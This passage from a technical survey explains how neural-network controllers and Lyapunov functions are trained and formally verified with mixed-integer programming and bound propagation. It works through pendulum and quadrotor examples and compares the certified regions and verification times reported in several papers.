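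The bounds on h come from the box of states. For example, if a neuron has h = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 and both states lie between −1 and 1, adding up the extreme values of each term gives a range of −2 to 3 for h. In the half of the box where x₁ is at least zero, h is never negative, so the neuron is always on. Then y = h, and the neuron needs no binary variable. Only undecided neurons, whose input can have either sign, need one.

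With k undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, the problem is a linear program, which is easy to solve. The solver avoids trying every pattern by using a form of branch-and-bound. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This loosens the problem (in the example it permits y = 1.2 at h = 0, where the neuron's real output is 0), so the result is an upper bound on the worst violation. The solver then sets one of the variables to 0 and to 1 in turn, computes a new bound for each case, and drops any case whose bound is below a violation it has already found.

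The solving time depends less on the size of the network than on how many neurons are undecided and how tight the bounds are. Tjeng and colleagues showed this on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they computed the neuron bounds from only the small set of images being checked, the main program took 0.08 seconds on average and the solver explored about two cases. When they computed the bounds from all possible images, the same check on the same network took 56 seconds and 650 cases. Tight bounds also let them verify image networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, because most neurons were decided in advance.

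A Lyapunov check is harder than an image check, which only covers tiny changes to the pixels. The decrease condition has to hold over a wide box around the target, where many more neurons switch on or off.

### One program for the whole closed loop

Dai and colleagues used networks of leaky ReLUs for the controller, the dynamics and V. Leaky ReLUs have a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs, and need only slightly different constraints from ordinary ReLUs. They first trained the dynamics network to imitate the robot in discrete time. In the mixed-integer program, the state enters the controller, the state and the resulting input enter the dynamics network, and the next state enters V. A second copy of V takes the current state, so that the program can compare the two values.

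| System | States | Neurons in the dynamics | Neurons in the controller | Neurons in V | Total, with V counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 46 |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 14 | 10 | 24 | 72 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 116 |

These networks are very small by the standards of machine learning, yet 116 undecided neurons have about 10³⁵ on/off patterns. The motor limits and the absolute values in V add more binary variables.

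V needs those absolute values to be positive around the target. A ReLU network is usually linear in a small neighbourhood of any given state, so if it is zero at the target, it is usually negative on one side of it. Dai and colleagues therefore add |R(x − x*)|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R(x − x*), where x* is the target and R is a trainable matrix. They build R so that this sum is zero only at the target.

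A one-state example shows how the program works. Let the next state be 1.5x + u, so that x grows when u = 0. Let u = −kx with k = 0.4, and let V = |x|, which is a small ReLU network because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). We require V to fall by at least 10 percent per step on the box from −2 to 2. The next state is 1.1x, so the violation is |1.1x| − 0.9|x|. In the pattern where x and the next state are both positive, this equals 0.2x, which is largest at x = 2. In the pattern where both are negative, it is largest at x = −2. The other patterns allow only x = 0, so the worst violation is 0.4.

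Dai and colleagues solve one such program for the decrease condition and another for positivity. The violation of each condition is zero at the target. If both maxima over the box are also zero, both conditions hold, and in principle they don't have to leave out a ball around the target, which dReal requires. In practice, they stop when the solver reports a maximum of around 10⁻⁶. The required decrease is also this small close to the target, so the check could still miss a violation there.

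### Two ways to train on the worst violation

Their first training scheme is the usual counterexample loop, with the MILP solver in place of dReal. Each search finds the worst counterexample and many others, and the trainer keeps a separate set of counterexamples for each condition.

The second scheme uses gradient descent to reduce the worst violation directly, treating it as a function of the network parameters, and keeps no training data. This is called min-max training because it minimizes a maximum. To get a gradient, the scheme fixes the binary variables at their optimal values and keeps only the constraints that hold with equality, which gives an explicit formula for the worst violation. In the one-state example, with x at 2 and both signs positive, the violation is 2(1.5 − k) − 1.8 = 1.2 − 2k. Its slope in k is −2, so a gradient step with step size 0.2 raises k from 0.4 to 0.8. The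 next state is then 0.7x and the violation is −0.2|x|, so the next call to the solver returns zero, at x = 0. The formula breaks down where a tiny change in the parameters would change the optimal binary values or which constraints hold with equality, and each gradient step requires solving the mixed-integer programs to optimality.

Neither scheme is guaranteed to finish. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) describes a loop that is guaranteed to finish, for a piecewise-linear system whose neural controller is already given. Each counterexample removes part of the set of candidates, and the next candidate is taken from the centre of what remains. Joint training of two networks has no set of candidates that can be cut down as easily.

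### The pendulum and the two quadrotors

For the pendulum, Dai and colleagues began with a box of angles within 0.2π (36 degrees) of upright and speeds of up to 1. Both schemes succeeded within a few minutes. They then widened the box in stages to the full circle and speeds of up to 5, starting each stage from the networks of the previous one. The widening took up to three hours.

For the 2D quadrotor, a drone confined to a vertical plane, the final box allowed positions up to 0.75 from the target, tilts of up to 90 degrees, velocities of up to 4 and an angular speed of up to 2.75. Training took 20 minutes on a small box and a day on a large one. In 10,000 simulations from a slightly larger box, the neural controller brought the drone to the target 9,996 times and an LQR did so 8,078 times. Many of the LQR's failures occurred because it commanded more thrust than the motors could supply,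 and it recovered from many of those states when the thrust limit was raised. The neural controller was trained with the thrust limit included.

To compare the two schemes, they ran each several times on relatively small boxes:

| System | States | Adding counterexamples | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 seconds | 1,005 seconds |
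| 3D quadrotor | 12 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The first scheme is much faster with two states but fails with twelve. Dai and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a few counterexamples represent a two-dimensional box well enough, but in twelve dimensions the networks can satisfy the conditions at all the stored states and still violate them badly elsewhere. Consistent with this, the loss on the 2D quadrotor fell steadily under min-max training but fluctuated wildly under the first scheme. The comparison is inconclusive, as they acknowledge, because the quadrotor average of 948 seconds leaves out two runs that timed out after six hours, and the 12-state results come from only three runs.

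A third program finds the lowest value of V on the boundary of the verified box and takes the sublevel set below it as the region of attraction, since the box itself is not one, as explained earlier. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* that this is not quite enough in discrete time, because the state can jump over the boundary.

### What the 12-state certificate covers

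The proof for the 3D quadrotor assumes that the drone moves exactly as the learned 20-neuron dynamics network predicts. Under that assumption, V is positive and decreases at every step throughout some box, within the solver's tolerance. Dai and colleagues don't give the size of that box or of a region of attraction for this system.

The learned model was also fairly inaccurate. Its mean squared error was about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for the other two systems, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. An error of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a typical mistake of 0.01 per step. In the one-state example, a mistake of that size could make V equal to 0.7|x| + 0.01 after a step, so V might rise whenever x is within about 0.03 of the target. A similar calculation for the drone could prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the target, but it would require a bound on the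 largest possible error, which a mean over sampled states does not provide.

In simulation, V always fell on the learned dynamics but sometimes rose on the standard equations of motion, although the drone still reached the target every time. Dai and colleagues compare this with an LQR, whose quadratic V is also derived from an approximation of the drone's dynamics. The comparison is fair, but an LQR's V is valid on the true dynamics sufficiently near the target, and they don't prove this for theirs.

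In 2025 Li and colleagues wrote that no previous method had given any estimate of the region of attraction for their 12-state quadrotor. This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' earlier result if it refers to the particular equations of motion, because the earlier proof was for a rougher approximation of the drone. It is wrong if it means that nobody had trained a controller and Lyapunov function for a quadrotor with twelve states. Li and colleagues' experiments do not settle the question, because they did not include Dai and colleagues' method. The blank entries for the three methods they did include mean that those methods did not cover the system, not that they were tried and failed. Li and colleagues also did not prove stability for their quadrotor. They simulated over a million trajectories from the estimated region, and all of them converged, but a gradient search could still find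 states where V did not decrease.

Summaries can omit whether a result holds for the true dynamics or only for learned ones. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) lists both Dai and Wu among methods with exact verification that reach six to twelve states, but Dai and colleagues' twelve-state quadrotor result holds only for the learned dynamics. Learned dynamics are also still used to test verification software. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the 2D quadrotor's dynamics with a shallow ReLU network so that the verifier doesn't have to handle sines or cosines.

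### Bounding the true dynamics

Wu and colleagues removed the learned model. They divide the box into cells and, in each cell, enclose the true dynamics between two linear functions. The program allows the next state to be anything between the two. This includes the real next state, so if the program finds no violation, there is none. If it finds one, they check it on the true dynamics. If it is a false alarm, the enclosure is too loose, and they split that cell further.

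For sin(x) between 0 and 0.5, for example, the straight line joining the endpoints lies below the curve and the tangent at the midpoint lies above it. These lines are at most about 0.01 apart. If we halve the cell, the gap in the half nearer zero shrinks to 0.0013. A cruder bound, which uses only the fact that the sine never changes faster than its argument, leaves a gap of 1 at x = 0.5. Wu and colleagues can use this cruder kind of bound for any Lipschitz function, meaning one with a limited rate of change, but they use the tighter lines where they can.

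More cells also mean more computation, because each cell needs its own program. For the PVTOL, another planar drone model with six states, they split the tilt into intervals of 0.25 and three velocities into intervals of 0.5. In a box from −1 to 1 in each dimension, that makes 8 × 4³ = 512 cells. To save some work, they first recheck only the cells that produced counterexamples, then recheck all the cells once those pass.

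Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) also verify cell by cell, and the quadratic terms in their V turn some of the programs into mixed-integer quadratic ones. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes another method that lists all the linear pieces of a ReLU Lyapunov function and certifies stability for the exact nonlinear dynamics.

### Cheap counterexamples from gradient search

Their second change was to produce most of the training data with projected gradient descent (PGD) instead of the exact solver. PGD starts from a random state, repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that makes the violation worse, and returns it to the edge of the box if it leaves. In the one-state example with k = 0.4, a search from x = 0.5 with steps of 0.3 reaches the worst state, x = 2, in five steps. With a more complicated V, the search may stop at a smaller local maximum or miss a violation entirely, so it can't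 prove that there are none. But it is fast and can run from many starting states at once.

Training begins with a controller from an LQR or from reinforcement learning, and a V trained for that controller. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw random states and run PGD from them. Keep the results that violate a condition, or come close to violating it, and store them in a buffer.
2. Update both networks on these states, a random sample from the buffer, and every counterexample the exact solver has ever returned.
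3. After a fixed number of such updates, run the exact solver on V and the controller.
4. Stop if it finds no violation. Otherwise add its counterexamples to the permanent set and start another round.

The random sample keeps training from distorting the networks in regions without recent counterexamples. When Wu and colleagues used the exact solver to find all the counterexamples, pendulum runs took more than 300 seconds instead of 8, and the success rate fell from 100 to 80 percent. On path tracking, the success rate fell to 10 percent. Each run was limited to ten minutes, so the slower search also left less time for training.

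### Convergence to a small box

Wu and colleagues exclude from verification a small box around the target that extends ε = 0.1 in each direction. Outside this box, V has to be positive and fall by at least a fixed amount ζ at every step. They prove that a motion starting at x₀ must then enter the box within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, because otherwise V would become negative.

The state may leave the box again, as it could leave Chang and colleagues' ball. But the dynamics, the controller and V all have a limited rate of change, so a single step from the box can bring V to at most c₂ε, where c₂ depends on those limits. If the set where V is at most c₂ε fits inside the verified region, the state stays in that set and keeps returning to the box. The constant c₂ also grows with any error in the controller's output at the target, so the theorem allows for controllers that do not hold the target exactly.

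This is a sounder treatment than calling the excluded states insignificant, but the exclusion is larger than its share of the volume makes it look. Wu and colleagues describe the small box as 0.01 percent of the verified region for the cartpole, a cart balancing a pole, and 0.0001 percent for the PVTOL. Those are shares of volume in four and six dimensions, so the excluded box is a tenth as wide as the verified one in each direction. The certified regions of attraction were much smaller than the verified boxes, with average volumes of 0.021 and 0.011. Cubes of the same volume would have sides of 0.38 and 0.47, compared with 0.2 for the excluded box.

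They used a larger outer box to set the level of those regions, so that no single step can carry the state out of the verified box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli later did the same.

### Results, and the hours that remained

Wu and colleagues ran the method with ten seeds on each system. The averages below are for controllers that start from an LQR.

| System | States | V falls up to | Time | Certified region (area or volume) | Success |
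|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 12 | 8.1 seconds | 61 | 100% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 3 | 9.8 seconds | 8 | 100% |
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 | 0.9 hours | 0.021 | 100% |
| PVTOL | 6 | 1 | 13 hours | 0.011 | 100% |

Every seed led to a proof, but the size of the certified region varied widely. For the pendulum, the standard deviation of the region's area was 31, half the average, and the largest area was 123. The LQR's quadratic function certified an area of 14. With the same torque limit, Chang and colleagues' method averaged 13 and succeeded on 20 percent of seeds.

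Replacing only the MILP solver with dReal shows that the gain over SMT-based methods came from the solver. dReal was slightly faster on the pendulum, at 6.0 seconds, but on path tracking it took 421 seconds on average and succeeded on 60 percent of seeds. It produced no proof for the cartpole in two hours or for the PVTOL in 24 hours. The test favours the MILP solver because the networks use ReLUs. However, Chang and colleagues' method, which uses smooth networks, also failed on the cartpole and PVTOL within the same time limits. In one cartpole run, their method completed only 167 calls to dReal in two hours.

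The MILP methods produced stability proofs for a four-state and a six-state system with their true dynamics, while the SMT-based methods produced none in the time allowed. The MILP methods still needed small ReLU networks and an exact solver inside the training loop. The average time rose from seconds for the pendulum to half a day for the PVTOL, even though PGD found most of the counterexamples.

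In *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024) kept Dai and colleagues' min-max training but used a V that is positive by construction, so only the decrease condition needed a mixed-integer program. This roughly halved the training time on systems with two to four states.

*Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic* (Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before the min-max training with the exact solver. This stage starts both networks from random parameters and simulates the closed loop for up to 15 steps at a time. One score between 0 and 1 measures how much V falls, and another measures how well the controller does its task, for instance how little effort it uses. The stage trains both networks to maximize a kind of average of the two scores that stays low unless both are high.

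The average time over five runs fell from 33 minutes 56 seconds to 1 minute 48 seconds on the pendulum, and from about four minutes to 15 seconds on a path-following vehicle. The controllers also settled three to four times faster. Both systems have only two states and use learned piecewise-linear dynamics, and the thresholds behind the scores needed some hand-tuning for each system. With a better start, the solver runs fewer times, but the final proof still involves the same number of neurons. The approach has not been tested on systems where a single training run takes days.

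## Bound propagation, and training that anticipates the verifier (2024 to 2026)

A mixed-integer solver finds the worst violation exactly, but proving that V decreases throughout a box only requires an upper bound on the violation that is not above zero. Bound propagation computes an upper bound in one pass through the network, with about as much computation as a gradient. On a large box the bound is usually too high to prove anything, so the verifier splits the box and tries again on the pieces, thousands at a time on a graphics processor. This is fast enough to certify controllers that receive only part of the state as input. The bounds can also serve as a training loss, which produces networks that are easy to verify.

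### Bounds on a two-neuron network

The function V = |x| from the one-state example is the sum of two ReLU neurons, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound V, bounds each neuron separately and adds the results. If x lies between −1 and 2, the first neuron is at most 2 and the second is at most 1, which gives an upper bound of 3 on V. This bound is correct but higher than the true maximum of 2, because the two neurons reach their largest outputs at different values of x.

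Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping x in the formulas. It replaces each neuron with two straight lines, one above it and one below. For a neuron whose input h lies between l < 0 and u > 0, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines

αh ≤ max(h, 0) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper lines for the two neurons are (2x + 2)/3 and (2 − x)/3. Their sum is (x + 4)/3, which is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2. In this case the bound is exact.

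The lower bound depends on the α chosen for each neuron. With α = 1 for the first neuron and α = 0 for the second, V ≥ x, and x can be as low as −1. With the same α for both, V ≥ 0, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes to tighten its bounds, hence the α in its name. The β refers to extra variables it uses when it splits a problem by fixing a neuron as on or off.

For a deeper network, the verifier works backward from the output. To get an upper bound, it replaces a neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then collects terms and repeats this for the previous layer, continuing until only the state variables remain. The result is a linear function, which is largest at a corner of the box. The lines also require a range for each neuron's input, which the verifier can get by running the same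 procedure on the earlier layers.

### Splitting the box

In the one-state example, training ended with the controller u = −0.8x, for which the violation |0.7x| − 0.9|x| is never positive. But on the box from −2 to 2, every neuron is undecided. The upper lines give |0.7x| ≤ 1.4 and the best lower lines give |x| ≥ 0, so the upper bound on the violation is 1.4 and the check is inconclusive.

Branch-and-bound cuts the box at zero. Each neuron stays either on or off throughout the right half, so the lines are exact and the violation is 0.7x − 0.9x = −0.2x, which is at most zero. The left half works the same way, so two pieces complete the proof. Interval arithmetic would do much worse. On a piece from a to b, it compares the highest possible V after the step, 0.7b, with the lowest possible 0.9V before it, 0.9a, so it succeeds only if b/a is at most 9/7. Covering the states from 2 down to 0.1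 would take 12 pieces on each side, and no finite number of pieces would reach the target.

The position of the cut matters too. A piece with the target in its interior, such as −0.5 to 1, always fails, because at x = 0 the upper line for |0.7x| is above zero, while any lower line for |x| is at or below zero. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the splitting rule in α,β-CROWN to favour cuts through the target. Even then, curved dynamics can leave a small gap there, so the tutorial by Li and colleagues allows a small tolerance near the equilibrium.

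α,β-CROWN first runs PGD to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds over the whole box of states once, and starts splitting only if those bounds are inconclusive. For Lyapunov conditions it splits this box, which has few dimensions, whereas for image networks it usually splits on neurons. A common rule is to cut each piece along the state variable whose coefficient in the linear bound, multiplied by the piece's width along that variable, is largest.

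### Why bounds loosen along the chain

The decrease condition passes the state through the controller, the dynamics and V, and loose bounds at one stage loosen the bounds at the next. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1. Its upper line passes 0.5 above the ReLU at h = 0. If loose bounds on earlier stages widen the computed range to −2 to 2, the line passes 1 above it. A neuron whose input lies between 0.5 and 1.5 is always on and needs no approximation, but if its computed range is −0.5 to 2.5, it adds a gap of 0.42 at h = 0. Later layers multiply these gaps by their weights. If V changes by 10 per unit of distance, an error of 0.01 in the next state becomes an error of 0.1 in V.

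The change in V that the verifier has to bound is also small. The quadrotor simulations in this line of work use time steps of 0.01 seconds, so one step barely moves the state. The verifier therefore has to prove the sign of a small difference between two much larger numbers. Keeping the state variables in the formulas helps, because terms common to V before and after the step can cancel, but the gaps from the nonlinear parts remain.

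### Products in the continuous-time condition

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound V′, which is a sum of products, each the slope of V in one direction times the speed of the state in that direction. To bound the slopes, α,β-CROWN adds the steps of the chain rule to the computation and propagates bounds through them. It then has to bound the products. The tightest linear bounds on a product are called McCormick envelopes, and at the centre of the two factors' ranges they are off by a quarter of the product of the ranges' widths.

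The tilted bowl and the linearized pendulum show how much this can matter. For them

V′ = (3x₁ + x₂)x₂ + (x₁ + x₂)(−x₁ − 2x₂) = −(x₁² + x₂²)

On the square where both states lie between 0.5 and 1.5, V′ is at most −0.5. The factors of the first product have ranges of width 4 and 1, so its gap at the centre is 1. Those of the second have widths 2 and 3, so its gap is 1.5. The true value of V′ at the centre is −2, and adding the two gaps gives a bound of +0.5, so the check fails even though V decreases throughout the square. Halving the sides of the square reduces each gap to a quarter, and the check then succeeds.

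Here we could multiply out the brackets by hand and cancel terms. We can't do this with a neural V, and we have only approximate bounds on its slopes. The discrete-time condition uses only the values of V, so products appear in it only if the dynamics or a quadratic V contain them. V can also be a ReLU network in a discrete-time proof.

### Requiring decrease only inside the sublevel set

The neural methods of Chang, Dai and Wu and their colleagues required V to decrease throughout a box or ball and then took the largest sublevel set that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues point out that this wastes effort. States inside the box but outside the sublevel set receive no guarantee, and V may be unable to decrease there at all. They require instead that every state x in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

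- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V falls by at least the fraction κ in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

The certified region is the part of the box where V is below ρ. The full sublevel set may extend beyond the box, because the proof separately rules out any step that leaves the box.

Their example is a two-state system in which each step multiplies the state by 0.9, with V equal to the squared distance from the target. In a box from −1 to 1 in each state, the older method certifies a disc of area 3.14, and the new one certifies the whole square, of area 4. The difference would be much larger with more states. With six states, the largest ball inside the box would fill only 8 percent of it, and with twelve, 0.03 percent.

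For each piece, the verifier computes bounds for both alternatives in the "or" and discards the piece as soon as it has proved either one. It may not need to check the decrease condition on a piece far from the target, because the lower bound on V there is already above ρ.

The method worked on the 2D quadrotor only with this change. When Yang and colleagues required decrease throughout the box, PGD kept finding counterexamples during training, so there was no point in attempting a proof.

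They also removed the exact solver from training. PGD first searches the surface of the box for the lowest value of V, which is multiplied by a factor greater than one to give the level ρ. PGD then finds counterexamples for the usual training loop. The loss penalizes large weights, which keeps the slopes small and the bounds tight, and it also penalizes selected states that lie outside the sublevel set. Those states initially come from a level set of the LQR's Lyapunov function. Training starts with a small box and widens it to a chosen size. The verifier runs only after training, and a bisection search finds the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds.

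To compare the verifiers alone, Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to check networks trained with Wu and colleagues' code. Verification took 129 seconds for the cartpole and 217 seconds for the PVTOL, compared with 448 and 1,935 seconds for the mixed-integer method. On the pendulum, the mixed-integer method was slightly faster because startup took up most of α,β-CROWN's running time.

This comparison also revealed an error in the earlier PVTOL result. Wu and colleagues' code should have left out only the small box around the target, but it left out every state with any coordinate within 0.1 of zero, which in six dimensions is 47 percent of the verified box. After they corrected the code, training on the PVTOL no longer succeeded. Their six-state results were therefore not proofs for the full box, and the largest system they had certified was the four-state cartpole.

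### Controllers that see only part of the state

All the controllers so far received the complete state. A real robot's sensors measure only some of it, and an observer estimates the rest. Yang and colleagues trained a neural observer together with the controller and V, and produced the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers that rely on an observer. At each step, the observer predicts the next state from the model and adds a correction, which a network computes from the difference between the actual and expected measurements. They designed the correction to be zero when the two agree, so a correct estimate stays correct.

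The proof has to cover errors in the estimate, so its state includes both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions. A pendulum with only its angle measured has four dimensions. The other test was a planar quadrotor that holds a constant height using six lidar rays with a range of 5 metres. Its horizontal position is irrelevant, so it has four true states and eight dimensions. Training also needed a separate loss for the observer's prediction error, because the observer easily became unstable without it.

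The motor in the pendulum test could supply only a third of gravity's maximum torque, less than in the weak-motor example. V was quadratic for both systems, so only the controller and the observer were neural networks.

### Training on the bounds themselves

PGD training stops changing a network once PGD can no longer find counterexamples, even if the verifier's bounds are still loose. In the one-state example with u = −0.8x, the counterexample loss is zero everywhere, yet the bound on the box from −2 to 2 is 1.4. The verifier then has to tighten the bound by splitting alone.

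Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, which appeared in its published form in 2026, instead reduce the bound by gradient descent. This is possible because every step of bound propagation is differentiable. For a controller u = −kx with k below 1.5, the bound in the example is 2(1.5 − k), so its slope in k is −2 and training raises k. Left alone, it would raise k all the way to 1.5, where the next state is exactly zero, although k = 0.8 already satisfies the condition. Splitting the box at zero removes the false violation without any change to the controller. The method, called CT-BaB, therefore splits the box during training:

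1. Cut the box into a grid of smaller boxes. The 2D quadrotor starts with 46,336.
2. Compute a guaranteed upper bound on the violation in each small box, and adjust the controller and V to reduce the positive bounds. A lightly weighted term also penalizes violations found by PGD.
3. After each pass through the data, split every box whose bound is still positive. Try a cut along each state variable and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
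4. When training ends, give all the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which checks them and continues splitting where necessary.

Another loss term penalizes high values of V when V is below ρ at too few random states. Without it, training could satisfy the condition trivially by making V greater than ρ almost everywhere. This term does not rely on an LQR.

The table gives verification times and estimates of the certified area or volume. The times for CT-BaB include loading the boxes from training but not the training itself.

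| System | Dimensions | Yang and colleagues: time | Region | Shi and colleagues: time | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 seconds | 239 | 1.8 seconds | 505 |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 39 seconds | 18.3 | 3.0 seconds | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 seconds | 6.3 | 5.3 seconds | 12.2 |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 3.3 | 49 seconds | 54 |
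| 2D quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Shi and colleagues also certified the PVTOL, which Wu and colleagues' corrected code could not. All these figures come from successful runs, and neither method succeeds on every random seed.

The quadrotor regions grow much less in width than in volume. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is about 1.9 times wider in each direction, and the sixteenfold gain for the six-state quadrotor is a factor of 1.6 in width. The volumes in the last row are tiny partly because the box itself has a volume of only about 0.001. Yang and colleagues' region there has the same volume as the box shrunk to 23 percent of its width in every direction, and CT-BaB's has the same volume as the box shrunk to 43 percent. The lidar comparison uses the same box for both methods, but for the six-state quadrotor, CT-BaB's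 box allows twice the range of tilts, so the setups differ in more than the training method.

Longer training uses up much of the time saved in verification. For the six-state quadrotor, training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time for training and verification rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. For the lidar quadrotor, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. That reduction also depends on reusing the boxes from training, because when α,β-CROWN started again from the whole box, it had not finished after 12 hours.

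For the lidar quadrotor, training ended with 20 million boxes, and the bounds verified 94 percent of them. To verify the rest, α,β-CROWN checked another 2.7 billion boxes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that verification may still fail after training when a system has too many states, and they suggest splitting on neurons as well as on states.

Training on bounds also works for certificates other than Lyapunov functions. *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis* applies linear bound propagation to a quadrotor with ten states and obtains a controller and a verified region in under ten minutes of training. The certificate proves contraction, meaning that motions starting near each other move closer together. The check involves 2ⁿ corner cases for n states, or 1,024 for this quadrotor.

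### Lipschitz networks and disturbances

CT-BaB keeps the form of the networks unchanged and uses training to find weights that give tight bounds. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) instead builds a fixed Lipschitz bound γ into the networks, which limits how fast their outputs can change. One way to do this is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Limiting the slope of V need not exclude any solution, since multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive constant gives another Lyapunov function.

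The restriction is meant to limit the second and third derivatives as well. For a network with L layers normalized in this way, the second derivative is at most (L − 1)γ^(3/2) times the largest second derivative of the activation function (0.77 for tanh). This bound grows linearly with depth, and the corresponding bound on the third derivative grows quadratically.

Suppose V has to be positive on an interval that extends 0.1 on either side of its midpoint. At the midpoint V is 0.05 and its slope is 0.2, and γ = 1. The Lipschitz bound alone gives V ≥ 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, which proves nothing. For a two-layer tanh network, a Taylor expansion with the second-derivative bound gives

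V ≥ 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.1 − ½ × 0.77 × 0.1² ≈ 0.026

so the interval needs no further splitting. The verifier computes bounds of this kind, including one based on the third derivative, and keeps the tightest. Wei and colleagues also prove what this saves. To bound a smooth function of n states to within δ, the worst-case number of pieces grows like (1/δ)ⁿ with the Lipschitz bound alone and like (1/δ)^(n/2) with the second derivative. For six states and δ = 0.01, those factors are 10¹² and 10⁶. The growth is still exponential in the number of states. The decrease condition is not smooth, because the controller uses ReLUs and its output is clipped to the motor limits, so they derived a separate bound for it.

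Their proofs, which are in continuous time, also allow for disturbances such as wind or friction. If d is a disturbance whose size is at most ε(x), and the matrix G describes how it enters the system, then

V′ ≤ ∇V·f + ‖∇V G‖ ε(x)

where f is the motion without the disturbance. Training and verification both require the right-hand side to be negative, so V falls whatever the disturbance does within its limit. A constant wind can keep a drone from settling exactly at its target, so the proof excludes a ball around the target and shows that the state ends up in a bounded neighbourhood of it.

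The same argument can cover errors in the model. If an engineer can prove that the true dynamics differ from a learned model by at most ε(x), the difference can be treated as a disturbance. Dai and colleagues had no such bound for their twelve-state quadrotor. Wei and colleagues do not supply one for any system and describe finding it as a separate problem.

The test systems had two to eight states. The largest were a 2D quadrotor, with six states, and a SCARA arm, an industrial robot arm with four joints and eight states. Verifying the decrease condition for the arm took 9.5 hours. The disturbances were small. Wind accelerated the quadrotor by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, and the force on the arm was at most 0.025 newtons, about the weight of a small coin. The excluded ball for the arm has a radius of 0.24, while the box extends only 0.5 from the target in its narrowest direction.

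On the pendulum, the new verifier checked the decrease condition in about 0.7 seconds, compared with 4 to 9 seconds for α,β-CROWN. On four of the other systems, α,β-CROWN returned "not a number" instead of a bound, and on the arm it stopped with an internal error. The comparison therefore shows that the new verifier is more dependable on these continuous-time conditions, but gives little evidence of how tight the two methods' bounds are on larger systems.

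### The price of easy bounds

A network that is easy to bound might be unable to represent the V that would certify the largest region. Wei and colleagues accept that their networks are less expressive than unrestricted ones and consider the loss worthwhile. Their tests give little sign that the size of V's network limited the certified region. Going from two layers to four enlarged that region from 71.9 to 75.2 percent of the box for the pendulum, and from 5.36 to 5.43 percent for the cartpole, where the decrease check took about six times as long. But all of these networks had the same Lipschitz restriction, so the tests do not show what an unrestricted network could have achieved.

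Shi and colleagues gave up more expressiveness in V, using a neural V only for the pendulum with full state feedback and for path tracking, and a quadratic V for every larger system. Their quadrotor regions are therefore ellipsoids, possibly cut off by the sides of the box. The controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer. Their gains on the quadrotors came from better controllers, better-chosen ellipsoids and a more efficient proof. They leave open whether a neural V would certify a larger region in six or eight dimensions. Yang and colleagues also used quadratic functions for their quadrotors, which they note are often easier to train.

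The box also limits these methods, because none of them can certify a state outside it. For the pendulum with a strong motor, CT-BaB's certified region fills 88 percent of the box, so a larger region would require a larger box. For the six-state quadrotor, the certified region fills only about 1 percent of the box. The user has to choose the box's size in advance, without knowing the true region of attraction. Li and colleagues considered these earlier frameworks still too conservative, and in 2025 they introduced a method that expands the box during training.

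## Why counterexamples alone stop working, and Zubov-guided sampling (2025)

A larger box leaves room for a larger certified region, but it also makes that region harder to find. As the number of states grows, the region of attraction takes up a smaller share of any box around it, so nearly all randomly drawn training states fall outside the region. Counterexample searches start from these states, and while the networks are still untrained, the searches find violations faster than training can remove them. Li and colleagues train V to approximate a Lyapunov function that reaches 1 exactly at the boundary of the true region. V therefore also provides an estimate of the boundary that is updated during training, and the program can use it to draw training states from both sides.

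### How little of a box the region fills

A disc that touches all four sides of a square fills 79 percent of it. The same comparison in more dimensions looks like this:

| States | Ball as wide as the box | Ball half as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 20% |
| 4 | 31% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 8% | 0.13% |
| 12 | 0.03% | 0.000008% |

With twelve states, only about one random state in 13 million would land in the smaller ball.

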